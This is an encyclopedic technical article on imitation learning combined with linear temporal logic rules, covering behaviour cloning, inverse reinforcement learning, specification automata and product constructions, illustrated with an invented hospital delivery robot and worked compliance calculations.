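# Imitation learning under explicit temporal-logic rules

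## Demonstrations, temporal-logic rules and why they are combined

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, learns to act from recordings of someone performing a task. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of states, usually with the action the demonstrator chose in each one. The agent receives no score for its own performance. Training produces a policy, a function that assigns a probability to each available action in the current state. Engineers use these methods for tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example.

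Some requirements are easier to state than to demonstrate. An example is "Do not enter the ward until you have used the sanitiser". A learner that had only recordings might need a great many of them to tell that using the sanitiser is a requirement and not a habit. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express such rules precisely enough for a program to check them. Imitation learning under explicit temporal-logic rules gives the learner both demonstrations and a set of rules that its behaviour must respect.

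The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In imitation learning, the agent is not given a reward function.

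### Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input, the demonstrator's action is the correct answer and the policy is the predictor. Given n demonstrations, the method picks from a class Π of candidate policies the one under which the recorded actions were most probable:

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi\!\left(a_t^{i}\mid s_t^{i}\right)$$

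This is the maximum-likelihood objective. When the policy is a table with a separate row for every state, we can solve it by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. If the demonstrator turned left on 30 of 40 visits to a state, the clone turns left there with probability 0.75. When there are too many states to count, a neural network replaces the table.

The best-known weakness of cloning is distribution shift. A small early mistake takes the clone to states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no recorded action to copy and is likely to err again. In the classical analysis, with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with the objective above, the growth is only linear if the demonstrator is deterministic and the complexity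 of the policy class does not grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's own policy, which may not hold when rules govern the order of events. For example, someone who sanitises first and delivers afterwards acts differently at the same junction depending on whether they have sanitised yet, and a policy based only on the present location cannot reproduce that.

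Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the demonstrator's goal as a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then derives a policy from that reward. *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) uses as its baseline a version of IRL in which the reward is a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as the chance that a move ends in an obstacle. The policy is a softmax, which favours actions with high long-run value but leaves the others some probability. The learner adjusts the feature weights to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Cloning maximises the same likelihood, but in IRL the policy can change only through the reward, which also assigns values to states that no demonstration reached.

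Another route to much the same place starts from averages. Many policies produce, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrator. The principle of maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, selects the policy among them that is otherwise the most random:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}f(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t}f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

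Here f is the vector of features, the left-hand average in the constraint is over the policy's behaviour, and the right-hand average is over the demonstrations. "Causal" means that the randomness of each action is measured given only what the agent could know when it acted. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why this matters with a sure path to a goal and a shortcut that fails half the time, with a reward of −100 for failure. A model that uses the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories treats chance outcomes as if the agent could influence them, so it can prefer the shortcut even though the sure path always has the higher expected return. They also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this constrained problem and maximum likelihood push the weights in the same direction. *Maximum Entropy Inverse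 Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents, using long-run averages instead of totals.

### What demonstrations leave unlearned

Demonstrations cover only part of an environment, and a learner can fit that part well without learning the rule behind it. Wen and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid, where the task was to visit two green cells in either order, avoid the red cells and finish at a yellow one. Every demonstration completed the task, but all of them started at the same blue cell and none covered the upper right corner.

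Maximum-likelihood IRL, without any rules, learned to repeat recorded moves and to reach the yellow cell quickly. The weights that should have favoured green cells and penalised red ones came out negative. One feature marked whether a move had occurred in the demonstrations, so the learner could fit the data with it and ignore the colours. The policy did badly away from the recorded routes. That feature was a design choice that invites overfitting, so the size of the failure is specific to this experiment. The underlying problem is general, because when every demonstration obeys a rule, the data contain no contrast from which to learn it.

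Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) argue in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* that a safety rule for a robot arm, such as a speed limit for the hand near fragile objects, is trivial to state in words but may take many demonstrations to infer.

A further difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and more demonstrations along the same routes do not fix this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. And the observed behaviour may happen to be optimal under two rewards that differ in substance. Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem in the paper that introduced IRL in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial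 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each common model of a demonstrator.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that someone who uses IRL only to imitate need not care whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. But Gleave and Toyer observe that candidate rewards can imply different best actions in states that never occurred in the demonstrations, and a deployed agent may well reach such states.

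Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* how a learned reward can fail when the environment changes. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on a grid where an agent had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69 (each later step counts for 69 per cent of the one before), an agent that maximised the learned reward behaved well. When they removed one of the recharging tiles and changed nothing else, an agent maximising the same reward went through the lava. They concede that a different discount factor would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to notice the fault and retune the number by hand.

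The same work describes a rule that no reward on individual states can express. If the agent steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. Whether it may recharge therefore depends on its past, which cannot be determined from its current tile. The state could include the whole history, but the number of states would then grow exponentially. The rule needs only two bits of memory, one for whether the agent is wet and one for whether it recharged while wet.

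### Linear temporal logic and its automata

LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, expresses requirements of this kind compactly. Its formulas combine atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators for time. They refer to environment states only through a labelling function L, which maps each state s to the set L(s) of propositions that are true there. A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on thus produces a trace, the sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. The rules are evaluated only on this trace, so two runs with the same trace satisfy the same rules, even if the robot moved differently.

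The truth of a formula is relative to a position i in the trace. For finite traces, the four main operators mean the following.

- X a, "next a", is true at i if the trace has a position i + 1 and a is true there.
- a U b, "a until b", is true at i if b is true at some position j, with j at or after i, and a is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
- F a, "eventually a", is shorthand for "true until a": a is true at i or at some later position.
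- G a, "always a", is shorthand for ¬F¬a: a is true at i and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) uses this definition for a related problem, in which the learner must infer an unknown formula from the demonstrations. The formula a U b ("a until b") is false if b never happens, even if a stays true throughout.

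Pnueli's logic originally applied to infinite traces, but a demonstration ends. There are two common ways to handle this mismatch. One is to adopt the finite-trace meaning given above, which researchers call LTLf. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) does this on the grounds that LTLf suits problems with a finite horizon. The other, which Wen and colleagues follow, is to keep the infinite-trace meaning and allow only co-safe formulas. A formula is co-safe if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction, whatever follows. "Eventually reach the ward" is co-safe because the formula stays satisfied once the robot arrives. "Never enter the ward" is not co-safe because the robot could still enter after any finite time outside.

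Conversely, any violation of a prohibition shows up in a finite beginning of the trace. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) calls a set of traces a safety language if every trace outside it has a finite bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation can repair. A prohibition can still form part of a co-safe rule if it has an end point, as in "avoid obstacles until you reach the goal".

This restriction excludes some tasks. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for a co-safe fragment of LTL, lists as a limitation that the method cannot learn tasks built on "always", such as endless patrols. Those tasks call for Büchi automata, which accept or reject infinite runs. *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2025) is a recent attempt to handle infinite horizons with these automata.

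For finite tasks, a simpler machine, the deterministic finite automaton, is enough. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and label set. *DeepDFA* (2026), a work on building temporal logic into neural networks, restates the known result that any LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. For a co-safe formula, the automaton accepts the finite beginnings that guarantee the formula is satisfied however the trace continues. Its accepting states are absorbing, so once the automaton enters one, it stays there. An automaton built from a rule set in this way is called a specification automaton. Many such automata also have a fail state, from which no accepting state is reachable.

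### A hospital delivery robot

The following example is an invention for the purpose of illustration and does not come from any published experiment. A delivery robot starts at a corridor junction J. From J it can move to a sanitiser H, which returns it to J, or to a ward W, which ends the run. Every move succeeds. The proposition h means that the robot is at the sanitiser, and w means that it is in the ward. The labelling function therefore gives H the set {h}, W the set {w} and J the empty set. The rule is

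(¬w U h) ∧ F w

or, in words, stay out of the ward until you have been to the sanitiser, and do get to the ward eventually. Wen and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for a robot that must grab one object before another. The rule is co-safe, because a visit to H followed by a visit to W fulfils it for good.

Its specification automaton has four states:

- q0, "not sanitised", is the starting state. An empty label leaves the automaton there, h moves it to q1, and w moves it to the fail state.
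- q1, "sanitised", is where the automaton waits for the delivery. Empty labels and further visits to the sanitiser change nothing, and w moves it to the accepting state.
- The accepting state means that the robot has fulfilled the rule.
- The fail state means that the robot entered the ward unsanitised, which no later action can repair.

A label with both h and w true would take the automaton directly from q0 to acceptance, but no place in this hospital has that label.

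In eight of the ten demonstrations, the robot goes J-H-J-W. The automaton reads an empty set, {h}, another empty set and {w}, and passes through q0, q1 and q1 to the accepting state. In the other two, the robot goes J-W, and the automaton moves from q0 to the fail state. Both of these runs are conflicts, meaning demonstrations that the rule set rejects. The operator may have been in a hurry, or the rule may omit an exception for emergencies, but the recordings do not show which.

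The automaton depends on accurate labels. For example, if h is true whenever the robot stands in the sanitiser bay, the automaton counts a visit even when the dispenser is empty.

Demonstrations are still needed when the rule is known, because a great many policies satisfy it. Suppose a robot always goes to the sanitiser, H, first and then, each time it is back at J, returns to H with probability p and delivers with probability 1 − p. For any p below 1, it satisfies the rule with probability 1. It visits the sanitiser an average of 1/(1 − p) times per delivery, which is a hundred times when p = 0.99. The automaton accepts these runs just as it accepts J-H-J-W. The demonstrations are needed to rule out such a policy, since none of the ten includes more than one visit to the sanitiser.

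A designer could forbid the second visit with a longer formula and handle each further oddity the same way. That works less well for preferences that come in degrees, such as speed or smoothness. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues admit that a yes-or-no formula cannot encode "run as fast as possible", but they offer a partial workaround. If a runner risks losing the race at every step, the goal "win the race" already gives the runner a reason to go fast. The hospital rule gives no such reason. Wen and colleagues consider a high-level requirement crucial to the task but think it may not capture everything one wants of a policy, and they leave the rest to the demonstrations.

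### Memory, learning objective and filter

A rule set can serve as memory. IRL on a Markov decision process usually assumes that the demonstrator's next action depends only on the present state, which is false at J in the hospital. The current automaton state supplies the missing history. In the enlarged environment, called the product, a policy can treat "J, not sanitised" and "J, sanitised" as different situations and choose H in one and W in the other. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) uses Büchi automata for the same reason, that they make explicit the memory a task requires, and its method updates the automaton state after every step from the propositions that are then true. Memory alone does not forbid any action, however, so a clone with a perfect record of whether it has sanitised can still copy the two demonstrators who had not.

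A method can bring the rules into the learning objective through the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of a given policy fulfils the rules. Wen and colleagues add a term for this probability to the likelihood of the demonstrations, with a trade-off weight μ. Under such a term, a good enough fit to the demonstrations can outweigh some loss of compliance. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, instead require the satisfaction probability to be at least a compliance threshold λ. Their learner maximises causal entropy and matches the demonstrator's features, as in the formula above, but only among policies that meet this threshold. This is a hard constraint, since no gain in fit can make up for falling below λ. The constraint applies to the probability rather than to each run, so with λ = 0.95, a policy that breaks the rules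 on one run in twenty is acceptable.

The remaining use filters the actions of an existing policy without changing how it learns. While the robot runs, a monitor follows the automaton and blocks any action that would lead to the fail state. In the hospital, it would block the move to W for as long as the automaton is in q0, even if the clone selects that move. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Logic Imitation*, have a related aim for continuous movement, where there is no short list of actions to filter. They give learned motions properties that let the robot carry out any discrete plan that an LTL formula specifies. The three uses can be combined, and Wen and colleagues already combine memory with a term in the objective. Rules can also be used without an automaton. Innes and Ramamoorthy, for example, turn an LTL formula into a differentiable penalty and train a neural network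 to keep both that penalty and the distance from the demonstration small.

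## Tracking rule progress with a product of environment and automaton

The product gives a policy both the robot's location and the state of the specification automaton. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) describe the construction in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* as a standard technique from model checking, the automated verification of systems against formal specifications.

### Building the product

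Take an environment with states S and transition probabilities T, and an automaton with states Q, starting state q₀ and transition function δ. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), made up of an environment state and an automaton state. The actions stay the same. When the robot takes action a in (s, q), the environment moves to some s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton then reads the label of s′:

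$$\bar T\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once s′ is known, only one q′ is possible, so the automaton adds no randomness. A product state is accepting if its automaton part is accepting, wherever the robot is.

Wen and colleagues pair the initial environment state with q₀, so their automaton doesn't read that state's label at the start of a run. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the automaton read that label first. If the hospital robot started at the sanitiser, it would count as unsanitised under the first convention and as sanitised under the second. Only the second agrees with the definition of a trace as beginning with L(s₀). In the example the robot starts at J, where the label is empty, so both conventions give (J, q₀).

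The invented hospital has three locations and four automaton states, which makes twelve pairs. Only five of them can occur in a run from (J, q0):

- (J, q0), at the junction and not sanitised
- (H, q1), at the sanitiser
- (J, q1), at the junction and sanitised
- (W, accepting), in the ward with the rule fulfilled
- (W, fail), in the ward with the rule broken

A program can build the product outwards from the initial state and never create the other seven.

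### Lifting a demonstration

Demonstrations contain locations and actions but no automaton states. The labels determine what is missing. To lift a demonstration into the product, a program starts the automaton, feeds it the label of each recorded state in turn and writes the resulting automaton state next to the recorded one. The actions stay as they were. J-H-J-W becomes

(J, q0), (H, q1), (J, q1), (W, accepting)

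and J-W becomes (J, q0), (W, fail).

Every recording has exactly one lifted version, and deleting the automaton states recovers the original. Lifting requires the labelling function and the automaton but no transition probabilities. Wen and colleagues point out that the demonstrator doesn't need to know the automaton exists.

If the rule changes, the designer can lift the same recordings again with a new automaton, but must then retrain the policy. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) avoids the retraining by learning from labelled demonstrations without any rule and adding the specification only at deployment.

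### Why the current pair is enough

A rule may depend on events arbitrarily far back, but the automaton state summarises everything about them that matters to the rule. If two histories lead to the same automaton state, exactly the same continuations fulfil the rule after either one. A policy that takes the location and the automaton state as input therefore needs no other history to comply with the rule.

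*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) restates a 2016 result by Sickert and colleagues about policies on the product. If a policy looks only at the current pair and maximises the satisfaction probability on the product, it also does so in the original environment, with the automaton as its memory. Using more of the past therefore cannot raise the probability of satisfying the rule. The result covers the automata for endless tasks, and finite tasks are the simpler case. However, it concerns only the rule, not the demonstrator's other habits. If the demonstrator also alternates between two wards from one delivery to the next, a policy on the product cannot reproduce this, because the automaton does not track it.

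In 2020, Memarian and colleagues tested how much this kind of memory helps. A simulated aircraft had to visit regions of several types in a set order. They compared IRL without memory, IRL with one flag per region type recording whether the aircraft had visited it, and IRL on the product, using an automaton their method had inferred from queries. The hardest task was to visit R0, R1, R2, R3 and then R0 again, and any other order counted as failure. On ten maps not used in training, the mean success rate was 0.003 without memory, 0.11 with flags and 0.96 on the product. On the easiest task, the flags did almost as well as the product (0.93 against 0.95).

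They attribute the flags' failure to the repeated region. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flags still show a different pattern at each stage of a correct run, so a policy that used them could in principle finish the task. The flags cannot record a wrong order or that the task is over. Part of the gap probably comes from how hard the reward was to learn with that kind of memory.

### Four clones of the hospital demonstrations

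The hospital example is small enough to separate the effect of missing memory from the effect of bad data. We clone by counting, as before, using either the eight compliant demonstrations or all ten, on either plain states or product states. The table gives each clone's satisfaction probability.

| Demonstrations | Cloned on plain states | Cloned on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Eight compliant | 0.5 | 1 |
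| All ten | 8/18 ≈ 0.444 | 0.8 |

In the eight compliant runs, the robot is at J sixteen times. It leaves for H eight times and for W eight times, so the plain clone chooses H half the time. The clone's first choice at J determines whether it complies, because going to W first breaks the rule, while going to H first leaves it sanitised for the rest of the run, and it will eventually deliver. The clone therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.5, even though every demonstration it learned from was compliant.

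On the product, eight of the sixteen visits are at (J, q0), and H follows each of them. The other eight are at (J, q1), and W follows each of them. The clone does what the demonstrators did and satisfies the rule every time.

The two conflicts add two departures from J to W, so H now makes up eight of the eighteen choices at J on plain states. On the product, both extra departures fall at (J, q0), where the clone now chooses H eight times out of ten, and the choices at (J, q1) don't change. The product clone's remaining failures therefore reproduce the demonstrators' own failure rate, and more memory would not remove them.

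More data would not help the plain clone either. With 8,000 compliant demonstrations, both counts would be 8,000, and the clone would still choose H half the time. The guarantee Foster and colleagues proved for cloning does not apply here because no policy on plain states behaves like these demonstrators.

The fault is also easy to miss in averages. A plain clone that chooses H with probability p visits the sanitiser an average of p/(1 − p) times per run. For p = 0.5 that is once, as in the eight demonstrations, and for p = 8/18 it is 0.8 times, the average over all ten. Checking the clone by its mean number of sanitiser visits would therefore show a perfect match, even though some runs include several visits and others none.

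A plain policy can do better than 0.5 if its designer gives up on imitation. Its satisfaction probability is p for any p below 1, so with p = 0.99 it complies 99 per cent of the time, but it makes 99 sanitiser visits per run on average. At p = 1 it never delivers. A step counter would be a simpler fix here, because the first visit to J always comes at the start and the second always two moves later. But if a blocked corridor could hold the robot at J, the step count would no longer distinguish the two visits.

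### Computing the satisfaction probability

On the product, the question "how likely is this policy to fulfil the rules?" becomes "how likely is it to reach an accepting state?", which is a standard reachability problem. Write x(s, q) for the probability of reaching an accepting state from (s, q) under the policy π. It is 1 if q is accepting, and 0 if the policy cannot reach an accepting state from there. For every other pair, it is the average of the values one step later:

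$$x(s,q)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,q)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\;x\big(s',\delta(q,L(s'))\big)$$

This gives one linear equation per pair. The policy being evaluated need not use the automaton state. For the plain clone with p = 0.5, the equations are

$$x(J,q_0)=\tfrac12\,x(H,q_1)+\tfrac12\cdot 0,\qquad x(H,q_1)=x(J,q_1),\qquad x(J,q_1)=\tfrac12\,x(H,q_1)+\tfrac12\cdot 1$$

The second and third equations give x(J, q1) = 1, and the first then gives x(J, q0) = 0.5. For the product clone trained on all ten demonstrations, the value at (J, q0) is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8.

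For larger products, Wen and colleagues mention linear programming or fixed-point iteration. The iteration starts with 1 at the accepting states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the equation to all pairs. After k rounds, each value is the probability of fulfilling the rule within k moves. For the plain clone, the value at (J, q0) is 0.25 after three rounds, 0.375 after five and 0.4375 after seven, and it approaches 0.5.

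Starting the iteration from zero matters when a policy can cycle forever without reaching acceptance. Suppose a policy always chooses H, even when it has already sanitised. The averaging equations then require only that x(J, q1) and x(H, q1) be equal, so any shared value satisfies them. Iteration from zero leaves both at 0, which is correct because this robot never delivers. Solving the linear equations directly requires first finding such pairs and setting their values to 0. The softmax policies of Wen and colleagues give every action a positive probability, so the set of pairs from which they can reach acceptance stays the same throughout learning, and this step is needed only once.

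Lifting and cloning work without the transition probabilities, but calculating the satisfaction probability exactly requires them. If they are unknown, one has to estimate the satisfaction probability by running the policy. Memarian and colleagues use the share of simulated runs that succeed. If the true value is 0.95, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.02.

The automaton is still useful when the dynamics are unknown, because its structure is known. Manganaris and colleagues search its graph for fail states. For each remaining state, they collect the conditions that would trigger a move into a fail state and negate them, which gives a list of what must stay true at that stage of the task. In the hospital example, the list for q0 would contain "not in the ward", and the list for q1 would be empty. Their agent then learns from experience which actions would eventually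 violate the current list. It uses reinforcement learning without demonstrations, but the same search would work on an imitation learner's automaton.

### Wrong labels

An error in a label can do damage twice, once when a program lifts the demonstrations and again when the robot runs.

Suppose the sanitiser's sensor missed one visit in the eight compliant demonstrations. The lifted version of that run stays in q0 after the visit and ends in the fail state, so a compliant demonstration looks like a conflict. The run's move to the ward is now counted at (J, q0), where the demonstrations show eight moves to H and one to W. The product clone chooses H there with probability 8/9, so its satisfaction probability falls from 1 to about 0.889, even if all later labels are correct.

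The opposite error, at run time, is harder to notice. If the sensor reports a visit while the robot is still at J, the automaton moves to q1 and the clone heads straight for the ward. The tracked run ends in the accepting state although the robot has broken the rule. A satisfaction probability computed with the assumed labels does not account for such failures. The risk also grows with each step, because the automaton cannot return from q1 to q0. With an independent one per cent chance of a false report at each step, a robot that spends 100 steps in the corridor has a 63 per cent chance of being wrongly marked as sanitised.

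Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable about rare events. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Their sensor detects 99 per cent of real coffee machines and correctly reports none in 99 per cent of the other cells. When it reports a coffee machine, the probability that one is there is only about 0.65, because far more cells have none.

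The usual remedy is to track a belief, which assigns a probability to each automaton state, instead of tracking a single state. After each step, the belief in q′ is the total probability of all combinations of an old automaton state and a new label that lead to q′. But this update can be badly wrong if the labelling errors are correlated. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that believes a certain cell holds gold with probability 0.3. If the robot digs there twice, the update raises its belief that it has obtained gold to 0.51, and more digging raises it further. The belief should stay at 0.3, because the cell either holds gold or doesn't, and digging there again provides no new evidence.

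Li and colleagues trained reinforcement learners on reward machines, which are automata that also issue rewards, and the errors affected how the agents behaved. Agents with the belief update dug at the same cell repeatedly. In a simulated house, they often stayed in the foyer while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. Agents that tracked a single automaton state from uncertain labels often reversed through a red light, because their forward-facing camera could not show it. A network that predicted the automaton state directly from the whole history performed best, about as well as an agent with perfect labels. In all but the simplest environment, this network needed 2,000 training episodes annotated with the true automaton states.

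The more recent agent by Parac and colleagues goes further by learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels, and it passes the belief to the policy as an input. On a coffee-delivery task with noise in the coffee sensor, it learned more slowly than an agent with a correct, hand-written machine but eventually performed as well. Their update treats errors at different steps as unrelated, so the mining example still applies to a sensor that always errs in the same place. Neither group trained on demonstrations, so their results don't show how much label noise harms an imitation learner in practice.

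### Larger automata and thinner data

The product has up to |S| × |Q| states. In the grid world of Wen and colleagues, which has 100 cells and a six-state automaton, that limit is 600. Size becomes a serious problem with several rules, because an automaton that tracks them all may need a state for every combination of their separate states. Ten rules with four states each give 4¹⁰, or about a million combinations, before we count any locations. If breaking one rule is enough to fail, all combinations that contain a fail state can be merged into one. If each rule's automaton has one fail state, this leaves 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 states. Some of these may be unreachable, as in the hospital.

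More states also mean fewer demonstrations for each. For a deterministic policy stored as a table, Foster and colleagues' bound on the squared difference between the clone's runs and the demonstrator's is proportional to the number of states divided by the number of demonstrations. Reaching the same bound on the product can therefore take |Q| times as many demonstrations in the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) relates the error of cloning to the "missing mass", the probability that the demonstrator is in a state that the recordings never include. Pairs that the demonstrator never visits don't add to the missing mass. But it cannot be smaller on the product than on the environment states alone, since a recording that contains a pair also contains its environment state.

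A clone that works by counting has no counts to choose from in a pair with no data. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) uses the common convention that the clone then chooses uniformly among the actions. For instance, if the recordings had stopped at the sanitiser, the hospital clone would choose between H and W at random at (J, q1). A neural network would instead generalise from similar pairs, which may or may not be better, because two pairs with the same location can require opposite actions.

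The choice of automaton also affects how a clone made by counting behaves. Wen and colleagues remark that any equivalent automaton works in principle and that only the computing time differs, but this is true only of the rule. For example, we could split q1 into "sanitised once" and "sanitised more than once" without changing which runs the automaton accepts. Suppose one demonstrator sanitised twice before delivering. A clone on the smaller product would mix that second trip into its choices at (J, q1), and might go back to the sanitiser three or four times. On the larger product it would go back at most once, as that demonstrator did, but its choice after a second visit would rest on a single recording.

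## Inverse reinforcement learning with a required probability of compliance

A clone trained on all ten hospital demonstrations breaks the rule on one run in five, even on the product, because the demonstrators broke it that often. Lowering that rate requires a training objective that includes compliance as well as fit to the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues did this in 2017 with the trade-off weight μ. Djeumou and colleagues later used the compliance threshold λ instead and extended the problem to robots that see only part of their surroundings.

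### A weighted sum of fit and compliance

Wen and colleagues define ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL on the product, so s below stands for a pair of environment state and automaton state. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, θᵀf(s, a). The action value Q is that reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the softmax policy depends on these values:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T(s,a,s')\sum_b\pi_\theta(b\mid s')\,Q_\theta(s',b),\qquad \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_\theta(s,b)}}$$

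The policy depends only on the differences between action values. In the invented hospital, the robot chooses H at (J, q0) with probability 0.8 if H is worth 1.39 more than W. A difference of 2.20 raises the probability to 0.9 and a difference of 4.60 raises it to 0.99, but no finite difference raises it to 1. Wen and colleagues value this softness because it can accommodate inconsistent demonstrations. However, it also gives the policy some chance of taking a forbidden move wherever one is available.

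Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$J(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)\;-\;\mu\sum_{s\in S_0}x_\theta(s)$$

The double sum is the negative log-likelihood of the lifted demonstrations. S₀ is the set of initial product states, and x_θ(s) is the satisfaction probability from s. The published experiment uses the plain sum of these probabilities, but the method allows any smooth function of them that never decreases when a probability rises.

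Gradient descent requires the derivative of x with respect to each weight. A change in a weight alters the action values, which alter the policy, which alters the satisfaction probability. Writing ∂ᵢ for the derivative with respect to θᵢ, the three steps are

$$\begin{aligned}\partial_iQ(s,a)&\approx f_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T(s,a,s')\sum_b\pi(b\mid s')\,\partial_iQ(s',b)\\ \partial_i\pi(a\mid s)&=\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\partial_iQ(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,\partial_iQ(s,b)\Big]\\ \partial_ix(s)&=\sum_a\sum_{s'}\bar T(s,a,s')\big[\partial_i\pi(a\mid s)\,x(s')+\pi(a\mid s)\,\partial_ix(s')\big]\end{aligned}$$

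The top and bottom lines are systems of linear equations, so a program can solve them directly. The derivative of x is zero in accepting states and in states from which acceptance is impossible.

The top line is approximate because it holds the policy fixed while differentiating Q, although the policy also depends on θ. The omitted term is the discounted covariance, at the next state, between the action values and their derivatives. It is small if the policy nearly always picks the same action there or if all actions there have similar values.

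Wen and colleagues describe the likelihood part of the objective as convex in θ, which would mean that descent on it cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The convexity follows if Q is linear in θ, as it is while the policy stays fixed. The satisfaction probability is not convex. In the hospital example, it is an S-shaped function of the gap between H and W, with slope p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing H at (J, q0). The slope is 0.16 at p = 0.8 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The satisfaction term therefore has little effect on a policy that nearly always breaks the rule, and descent can stall there unless the demonstrations also favour the right action.

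### The ten-by-ten grid

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the grid described earlier, where IRL without rules had learned to ignore the colours. The robot can move in four directions from each cell, and it cannot leave the yellow cell. The specification automaton has six states:

- q0, no green cell visited
- q1, only green cell 1 visited
- q2, only green cell 2 visited
- q3, both visited
- qt, the accepting state, for a robot that reached yellow after both green cells without touching red
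- qf, the fail state, for a robot that touched red or reached yellow too early

This automaton is stricter than the published formula. The goal part of the formula is ((¬y) U (F g1 ∧ F g2)) ∧ F y, where y marks the yellow cell. If the robot visits both green cells at any point in the run, F g1 ∧ F g2 is already true at position 0, so the "until" is fulfilled immediately and doesn't restrict when the robot may enter the yellow cell. The difference is harmless on this grid because a robot that enters yellow too early can't visit the remaining green cells afterwards. If the robot could leave the yellow cell, an automaton built from the formula would accept runs that enter yellow before visiting both green cells. The formula (¬y U g1) ∧ (¬y U g2) ∧ F y expresses the intended task.

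The reward has five features:

- f1 is 1 if the state and action occurred together in a demonstration, and 0 otherwise.
- f2 is the probability that the action leads to qt for the first time.
- f3 is the probability that it leads to q2 or q3 for the first time.
- f4 is minus the probability that it leads to a red cell.
- f5 is −1 for every step before the task is complete.

A program can generate f2, f3 and f4 from the automaton's transitions. The published list for f3 omits q1, so a robot that starts with green cell 1 gets no credit for it at that point.

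The experiment compares three cases. In case 1, the learner has only the environment, the labels and the demonstrations, and simpler features for reaching a yellow or green cell replace f2 and f3. In case 2, it learns on the product but still maximises likelihood alone. Compared with case 1, the satisfaction probability improved greatly, and the weight on f3 moved away from zero. But the weight on f4 stayed small, and the policy did worst in the upper right corner, away from the demonstrations. The product records that a robot has touched red, but the demonstrations all comply, so the learner has no violations to compare them with.

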